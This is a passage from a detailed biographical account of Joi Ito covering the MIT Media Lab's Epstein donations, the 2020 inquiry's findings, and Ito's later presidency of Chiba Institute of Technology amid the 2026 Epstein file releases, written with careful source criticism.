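Two days later the New Yorker published an article by Ronan Farrow based on emails from Signe Swenson, who had worked on the lab's fundraising. In NPR's *Whistleblower On MIT And Epstein* (2019), Swenson recalled that while applying for the job she told the lab's head of fundraising, Peter Cohen, that courting Epstein was "a terrible idea". She later left, partly because she felt that her job "was to protect other people's secrets".

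Ito resigned as director and professor on September 7, the day after the article appeared. That morning MIT's president, Reif, had ordered an outside inquiry, which he announced to the university in *Fact-finding and action on the Media Lab* (2019). Ito also left the board of MIT Technology Review, the university's magazine. Axios' *MIT Media Lab director resigns over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein* (2019) reported that he left the boards of the New York Times Company and the MacArthur Foundation too. Arwa Mboya, a student who had called for the resignation, told NPR in *Director of MIT's Media Lab Steps Down Over Ties to Disgraced Financier* (2019) that much of the article was not new to her. She thought the press coverage had changed Ito's mind.

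### What the inquiry corrected

Farrow's article reported that the lab hid its dealings with Epstein from the rest of the university. According to the article, Epstein was listed as "disqualified" in MIT's donor database, but the lab took his money anyway and marked it as anonymous to conceal the amount. In NPR's *Ronan Farrow On MIT And Jeffrey Epstein* (2019), Farrow added that MIT's policy had been to refuse Epstein's money after his conviction. He said Epstein had given or directed up to $7.5 million, compared with the $800,000 that MIT had admitted.

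Braceras and colleagues contradicted much of this. MIT had never coded Epstein as "disqualified" in its donor database, and that code marks past donors who have gone quiet or lost interest, without barring them from giving. MIT had no policy against his money, and three vice presidents had imposed the anonymity. Cohen, whose emails the New Yorker had quoted, complained in *Jeffrey Epstein's Money Tainted My Workplace* (Quillette, 2020) that the magazine refused to correct the article even after the inquiry reported. He is right about the database, but the inquiry confirmed that the lab kept Epstein's name off its gifts, that he visited repeatedly, and that staff disliked the arrangement enough to call him "Voldemort".

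It is less certain how much Reif knew. Six days after the article, he disclosed that senior administrators had known of the gifts and that he had signed a letter thanking Epstein in 2012 (The Tech, *Goodwin Procter investigation discovers letter signed by President Reif*, 2019). The inquiry found that Reif signed about 500 such letters a year and knew nothing of Epstein's record. It also found that he had written "Epstein – Joi Ito" on an agenda for an April 2015 meeting of the Senior Team, MIT's president and top administrators. In August 2019 he emailed Ruiz that he remembered the team's conversations, but that his recollection was "probably faulty". The lawyers concluded that any discussion had been too brief to alert him to Epstein's crimes. The minutes record no discussion, so that conclusion relies heavily on the memories of those present.

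Epstein's role in the largest donations remains the least clear. He claimed to have arranged two gifts to the lab in 2014, $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from Leon Black, the co-founder of the investment firm Apollo. Gates's representatives denied that Epstein had anything to do with the Gates gift. The inquiry found no evidence that either man had passed on Epstein's own money, which leaves open whether Epstein prompted them to give theirs. MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein* went further than the inquiry and reported no evidence that Epstein had arranged the donations at all. Cohen, writing in Quillette, recalled drafting a proposal to Gates after Epstein told Ito that Gates wanted to see one. That would make Epstein at least a go-between in the approach, though it does not show that he influenced the gift.

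Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) connected these gifts to Ito's 2013 suggestion of swapping donations. Axios argued that if Epstein did arrange Black's gift, he and Ito had already shown how to get round any rule about donors. The lead investigator told Axios that the firm had been "unable to connect" with Black's representatives. Axios wrongly treated the lack of evidence against a link as support for one, but the weakness it described is real, because checking a donor will not reveal who asked for the gift.

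The inquiry was also limited by incomplete access to private email accounts, text messages and deleted emails, and it covered off-campus meetings only if they related to gifts or visits. Bach declined an interview, and the lawyers rejected the conditions set by counsel for the former employee who had spoken to the New Yorker. Goodwin Procter had worked for MIT before, so the governing board valued having a second firm, Paul Weiss, with no earlier ties to MIT, according to MIT News' *Jeffrey Epstein and MIT* (2020). Reif, Ruiz and the board's chairman, Robert Millard, recused themselves from overseeing the inquiry. In March 2026, when newly released documents revived the subject, Ito pointed to this inquiry.

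### The argument over tainted money

Even people who condemned Epstein disagreed about whether to take his money. Negroponte and some of Ito's other advisers thought society is better off when money from a bad source goes to a good use. The Tech's *Media Lab Cofounder Nicholas Negroponte defends Joi Ito* (2019) reported that Negroponte later told the Boston Globe he would give the same advice "based on what we knew at the time", but that what is now known about Epstein's sex trafficking would rule the money out. That distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the Wikipedia page Ito had sent Negroponte in March 2013 already reported the conviction and said that at least 40 girls had come forward.

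According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some people at MIT thought the outrage was selective, because MIT had recently taken Saudi money and welcomed Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, whom many held responsible for the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. One former member of the lab was more appalled by MIT's ties to David Koch, whose family had funded groups that deny climate change. The comparison shows an inconsistency, but MIT could remove it just as well by refusing more donors.

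Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and friend of Ito's, defended the secrecy of the gifts, though many readers thought he was defending the gifts themselves. In a long essay after the resignation, he argued that universities take a great deal of money from corrupt sources and that, if they are going to do so, they should at least keep it from improving the donor's reputation. But Lessig, who had himself survived sexual abuse, called it a mistake to take Epstein's money "even if anonymous", because of the risk that people at the lab would learn that a paedophile's gift had helped to support them. He later sued the New York Times over a headline that suggested he thought otherwise, as he explains in *LESSIG v NYT*.

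The facts in the Goodwin Procter report count against that defence of secrecy. Epstein advertised his gifts anyway and used them to meet professors, while anonymity hid them from colleagues who might have objected. Millard distinguished anonymity from secrecy when Ito approached him in 2016 for help with Epstein: "Anonymous not the same as secret of course." He told the lawyers that a donor may ask for privacy but an institution should not insist on secrecy. Kate Manne, a philosopher at Cornell, was angry that Lessig's essay never mentioned the girls Epstein had abused.

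Braceras and colleagues blamed the vice presidents for weighing the risk to MIT's reputation without asking whether the money fitted the university's values or how it would affect people on campus, especially survivors of sexual assault. The lab's own staff had been telling Ito much the same for years. The benefit was also small, since everything Epstein gave the lab over five years came to less than 1 percent of its annual budget in 2018. The argument that the money would be put to good use might have been stronger for the millions Ito was hoping for, but a larger gift would also have given Epstein more influence over the lab.

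### What MIT changed

The inquiry reported on January 10, 2020. It attributed the decision to accept the money to "collective and significant errors in judgment" but found that the vice presidents had acted in good faith and gained nothing personally. By then Newton and Morgan had retired and Ruiz had announced his departure. MIT put Lloyd on paid leave and promised $850,000, the full amount of Epstein's gifts, to charities for survivors of sexual abuse.

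MIT also introduced an interim review of every large gift, overseen by the provost and the vice presidents for research and finance. One committee began writing principles for judging donors and other outside partners, while another examined how MIT seeks and accepts gifts. Reif ordered stronger protection for whistleblowers, a more secure donor database and guidelines on visitors who might pose a threat. None of the measures announced that day expressly covered gifts that one person arranges and another pays for.

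Cohen doubted that new rules would be enough, because universities judge fundraisers by the money they bring in and give them no credit for refusing gifts. Harvard's experience offers some support for this. Its president had banned gifts from Epstein after the 2008 conviction, but according to Quillette, Harvard's inquiry found that some staff and professors kept cultivating him.

Three days after Ito resigned, MIT put the Media Lab under an interim committee of five faculty and senior staff. Dava Newman, an MIT aerospace engineer and former deputy administrator of NASA, took over as director in July 2021.

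## Return to Japan and the presidency of Chiba Institute of Technology, 2019 to 2026

After leaving MIT, Ito returned to Japan and soon took on public roles again. In 2021 he became an adviser to the Digital Agency, a new government body for moving public services online. Jeffrey Hall, a lecturer at Kanda University of International Studies, described Ito's return to public roles in *Tech entrepreneur Joi Ito sent thousands of emails to sex offender* (2026), an article for the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Hall noted that the Japanese media had barely covered the MIT scandal.

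In November 2021 Chiba Institute of Technology made Ito director of its new Center for Radical Transformation, also known as the Henkaku Center. The center works on AI and on "web3", a loose name for internet services that run on blockchains. According to a report in the weekly Shukan Bunshun, which Hall cites, the conservative journalist Yoshiko Sakurai had arranged for Ito to meet the university's leaders. Sakurai had written a book with Ito in 2002.

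Ito became president of Chiba Institute of Technology on July 1, 2023. The private university in Narashino, near Tokyo, has about 10,000 students and 17 departments, according to Digital Garage (2023), the internet company Ito co-founded. He remained the company's chief architect and said he looked forward to collaboration between the company and the university. In 2024 he also began advising the Global Startup Campus Initiative, a government programme to build a technology hub in Tokyo with leading universities.

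| Post | Start | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, Digital Agency | 2021 | Announced departure for March 31 |
| Director, Center for Radical Transformation | November 2021 | In post in January |
| President, Chiba Institute of Technology | July 2023 | In post in April |
| Adviser, later steering committee member, Global Startup Campus | 2024 | Term ended March 31 |
| Executive officer and board director, Digital Garage | Co-founder in the 1990s | Company announced departures for March and June |

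### Teaching with AI

Ito's main AI project at the university is a course he runs himself. It began in the 2021 academic year as an introduction to web3 and became "web3/AI" in 2025, when 240 undergraduates, graduate students and working adults took it online.

That spring the university added what it called Japan's first AI university lecturer. It explained the system in a press release, *千葉工業大学、国内初となる「AI大学講師」を共同開発* (2025). The software records each student's assignments, comments and questions. The university then issues that record as a "verifiable credential", a file with a digital signature that lets anyone check who issued it and whether somebody has altered it. A customised version of ChatGPT reads the file and adapts its conversation to the student. For example, it asks why the student holds a view or how the matter would look from another angle.

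The university claimed that the signed records would also stop the AI from inventing facts, because it would consult only data that the institution had certified. The signature cannot guarantee this, because it proves only that an assignment is genuine, and the student may have misunderstood blockchains when writing it. ChatGPT also still writes its own answers, and it can be wrong about the subject even when it has the student's history right.

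The trial was due to run until July 2025 and compare the system with conventional teaching. Chiba Institute of Technology planned to measure understanding, retention, critical thinking, study time, satisfaction and drop-out rates. In January 2026 it published survey results for the course in *千葉工大、「バイブコーディング」で人材育成を本格始動* (2026), but credited them to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI writes the code. The release does not mention the AI lecturer, so its figures cannot show whether the lecturer was effective.

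The survey asked 136 participants about their experience of building software products before and after the course.

| Experience | April 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 39 |
| Built something alone | 27 | 35 |
| Built something in a team | 16 | 37 |
| Built products repeatedly | 8 | 25 |

The university's headline claim is that the share of people with experience rose 2.6 times, from 17.6 to 45.6 percent. That calculation leaves out anyone who had built something alone. With them included, the number of people with experience rose 1.9 times, from 51 to 97. The university also claimed that more than 60 percent of the beginners became makers, but the figure in its own table is 54 percent.

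Even the lower figures are hard to interpret. There was no comparison group, and the university does not explain why the survey covers 136 people when 240 were enrolled in May. The point of the course was to build things, so some increase was almost certain. More surprisingly, 39 people still reported having built nothing. Participants' average confidence in their technical skills rose from 2.09 to 3.06 on a five-point scale, which may be a real benefit but does not show that their skills improved. The 75 products that people made are better evidence. They include an app that went into use on campus and a service that raised outside money.

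The 2026 course had places for 300 people and ran from April to July. It centred on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Mixed teams of students and working adults each tackled a social problem, using tools that included Amplifier, an experimental Microsoft system for building agents. Ito said he wanted to train engineers who would treat AI as a creative partner and ask questions based on their own values. This resembles his earlier idea of extended intelligence. But the published outline of the 13 classes, which starts with finding a problem and ends with pitching a prototype, lists nothing on ethics or regulation. Those were the subjects of the fund he had helped to run.

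Chiba Institute of Technology began giving its staff ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, according to its February 2026 newsletter. Its news page lists an October 2024 agreement with Arizona State University on educational opportunities for students. In May 2026 the university announced joint research with Mitsubishi Electric on "physical AI", meaning AI that operates machines in the real world. In June 2025 it gave an honorary doctorate to Reid Hoffman, one of the fund's two largest donors.

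### What the Epstein files added

On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of documents on Jeffrey Epstein, following a smaller release in December. News reports give very different figures for how often Ito appears in the documents. Reuters' *Epstein Fallout Spills Over to Japan* (2026) mentioned more than 4,000 emails that showed his close ties with Epstein. Hall wrote that Ito had sent Epstein over 8,000 emails. Ito's name appears more than 10,000 times, according to the journalist Taro Iwata, whom Hall also cites.

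The last figure is the easiest to explain, because a single email can contain Ito's name several times and other people also wrote about him. The first two conflict, since Ito can hardly have sent 8,000 emails if the total was about 4,000. Duplicates are a likely reason, because large email collections often hold several copies of a message and each reply may quote it again. Neither Reuters nor Hall explains how the emails were counted, so the lower figure is safer.

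Appearing in the files, even often, is not evidence of a crime. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, had to correct its article *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) because it had at first mentioned Ethan Zuckerman, whose name is in the files even though he had refused to meet Epstein. Iwata found no proof of criminal wrongdoing by Ito, but argued that a university president with public responsibilities should explain the relationship more fully.

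The files show more than MIT's inquiry did about whom Ito brought to Epstein. The new emails show that Ito introduced Epstein to Vincenzo Iozzo, a computer security specialist, in 2014. The same year Linda Stone, who had introduced Ito to Epstein, recommended an MIT undergraduate working on Bitcoin to Epstein, telling him that she and Ito both thought he would find the student "super interesting". The student appears to have met Epstein several times between 2014 and 2018.

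Iwata also found signs that Ito had visited Epstein's private island three times. Hoffman confirmed one visit in a post on X, which Tokyo Reporter (2026) quoted. He said he went with Ito, who "had asked me to help MIT fundraise from Epstein", and that he regretted ever dealing with Epstein.

Some of this closeness was already public. Braceras and colleagues had quoted a June 2013 email in which Ito told Stone he was thinking of accepting an invitation to the island. A month later, Ito told a worried colleague he had already talked to Epstein for about 30 hours. The 2026 files therefore added more to what was known about the scale of the friendship, and the number of people it drew in, than about its character.

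### Late coverage in Japan

Hall's main complaint was that Japan's large newspapers and broadcasters treated the files as a foreign story. On February 20 the public broadcaster NHK published an overview that named American, British and Norwegian figures but nobody from Japan. Kyodo News carried one of the first mainstream reports about Ito three days later, but it covered only his ban from a hacker conference and left out the thousands of emails. Meanwhile, a parliamentary candidate who had once headed the Digital Agency posted a video of Ito endorsing him, then deleted it after heavy criticism online. According to Hall, no mainstream outlet reported that either.

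Yasuomi Wada, a professor of journalism at Waseda University, blamed an excessive fear of causing trouble or attracting lawsuits. Some caution was reasonable, because social media users were reading wild theories into emails that were often ungrammatical and hard to follow. But Ito's government posts and his record at MIT were easy to check. Hall thought Japanese editors tend to wait until they can cite foreign coverage, and later events fit that view. The New York Times published reports on Ito in late February, and within days a minister was answering questions about him and the Sankei newspaper was reporting on his future.

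### The posts Ito lost and kept

In February 2026 DEF CON, the hacker conference held in Las Vegas each summer, banned Ito, Iozzo and the technologist Pablos Holman, according to Nextgov's *DEF CON bans hackers, technologists named in Epstein documents* (2026). The emails connected all three to Epstein's efforts to attend. Jeff Moss, the conference's founder, said that as far as he knew Epstein never came, but his "impression" was that Ito had been "the main conduit of getting tech people involved with Epstein".

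Nextgov's only evidence of Ito's part in the conference plans is the introduction to Iozzo, which is thin support for such a broad description. A spokesperson for Iozzo called the bans "entirely performative" and complained that there had been no investigation beforehand. Geo News' *Epstein-linked men banned from future DEF CON hacking conferences* noted that nobody had accused any of the three of a crime. But a private conference can apply a lower standard than a court, and may exclude people for helping a convicted sex offender reach its members.

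The government had committed 64 billion yen, about $407 million, to the Global Startup Campus and needed prestigious partners. According to the New York Times, as summarised in NDTV's *Forced To Quit Over Epstein Ties, How Joichi Ito Rebuilt His Career*, officials approached MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Keio, which had awarded Ito his doctorate, and all four stepped back. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said in 2025, "We will not be part of any project that involves Joi." Interviews and internal emails indicated that Ito's past with Epstein was a major concern, though it may not have been the only reason in every case.

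The universities had begun to withdraw before the new emails were released in January, so the emails cannot have caused the first withdrawals. In Ito's defense, Japan's cabinet secretariat said it had not confirmed any wrongdoing, and the official in charge told Reuters that Ito "has never been convicted of any criminal act" and that his expertise was vital. Neither point addressed Hebert's criticism, which did not accuse Ito of a crime, and an adviser who drives away the partners a project needs is a practical problem whatever his legal position.

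On February 27 Digital Garage announced that Ito would retire as an executive officer by the end of March and leave the board in June. It gave no reason. The same day the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, declined to say whether his agency would investigate Ito, because the agency could not act on uncertain information. Sankei then reported that the Global Startup Campus would drop Ito when his term ended in March, although an official told Reuters that nobody had decided.

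Ito (2026) wrote on his blog that he would not seek another term with the Global Startup Campus because its initial objectives had "reached a milestone". He did not mention the partners that had stayed away. He also wrote that he would leave his Digital Agency role on March 31 to concentrate on the university.

He kept the presidency. On April 5 he welcomed 2,846 new students, according to the April newsletter of Chiba Institute of Technology (2026). He told them that few universities took AI as seriously as theirs, and that knowing what they wanted to do with it mattered as much as learning to write software.

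### The two statements and the 2020 inquiry

The university had already backed him in *Regarding Media Coverage Concerning Our University's President* (2026), published on February 28. It said its trustees had checked Ito's background and read the Goodwin Procter report before appointing him. It claimed that the lawyers had examined "all emails" between the two men, and said Ito had raised money "under MIT's authorization and oversight". It added that Ito had again told the university he never knew of or took part in anything illegal or improper. It concluded that its trust in him "remains unchanged".

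In his March statement, Ito expressed "deep regret for the concern caused to everyone" by what he called speculative coverage. He said raising money had been a core part of his job and could involve home visits and conversations about family. He wrote that he had taken advice before accepting Epstein's money and that MIT's senior leaders had approved it on conditions. He said he had never seen evidence of Epstein's "horrific conduct" and would have cut all ties if he had known what has since emerged. According to Ito, the inquiry had examined his emails, "including personal emails", and confirmed that he "had not violated any laws or policies".

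Ito was right that some coverage contained errors. MIT had never barred Epstein from giving, and three vice presidents knew about the gifts. In 2026, NDTV still reported that Ito had helped conceal the source of "millions of dollars" in donations, but the inquiry traced $525,000 from Epstein to the Media Lab.

The claim about laws and policies goes further than the report. Braceras and colleagues wrote that "their decision did not violate any law or breach any MIT policy", where "their" refers to the three vice presidents. The lawyers also concluded that accepting the money could not have violated policy, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors. WBUR's *3 MIT Leaders Who Approved Jeffrey Epstein Donations Did 'Serious Damage'* (2020) also noted this point.

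The second finding also helps Ito, because he could not have broken a rule that did not exist. But it covers only the decision to take the gifts, not the rest of his dealings with Epstein, and the summary of findings contains no general clearance of him. MIT had not asked for one. According to MIT News, the review focused on the gifts, the visits and what senior leaders knew about them. The summary includes an accusation of deliberate concealment against Seth Lloyd but none against Ito. That counts in Ito's favour, but it is weaker than the confirmation he described.

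The university's claim about "all emails" is harder to defend. The lawyers collected messages from 58 people at MIT and read only those containing particular search terms. They also had incomplete access to private accounts and deleted messages. Ito's wording is more careful and may well be accurate, because the lawyers could have examined some personal emails despite those limits. The distinction matters because the university cited the 2020 inquiry to answer questions about documents released six years later. Those documents include emails between Epstein and people outside MIT, which the inquiry had no obvious way to obtain.

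MIT's "authorization and oversight" covered the gifts but, as far as Braceras and the other lawyers could tell, not Epstein's visits to campus. Oversight of the gifts also depended partly on what Ito told his superiors. In June 2013 he and his staff were preparing to persuade MIT to keep Epstein's first gift, and Ito later told the lawyers that he had followed Stone's advice to point to Epstein's donations to Harvard. That November Stone told him that Harvard would not let one of its professors take Epstein's money. The lawyers found no evidence that Ito told anyone at MIT.

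Ito has said that he never became aware of any evidence of Epstein's later-revealed conduct. Whether that is true depends on what counts as evidence. He had known about Epstein's conviction since 2013. In January 2015 the lab's head of development wrote to him about an allegation that Epstein had forced an under-age girl to have sex with Prince Andrew and others. Ito replied that he was discussing it with Epstein, and that it was "possible, not likely, but possible" that the new claims would help clear him. He also advised Epstein on how to "mollify the bad press" after articles about a lawsuit by Epstein's victims. Ito therefore went on seeking money after he knew of grave accusations, although knowing of them is not the same as having seen proof.
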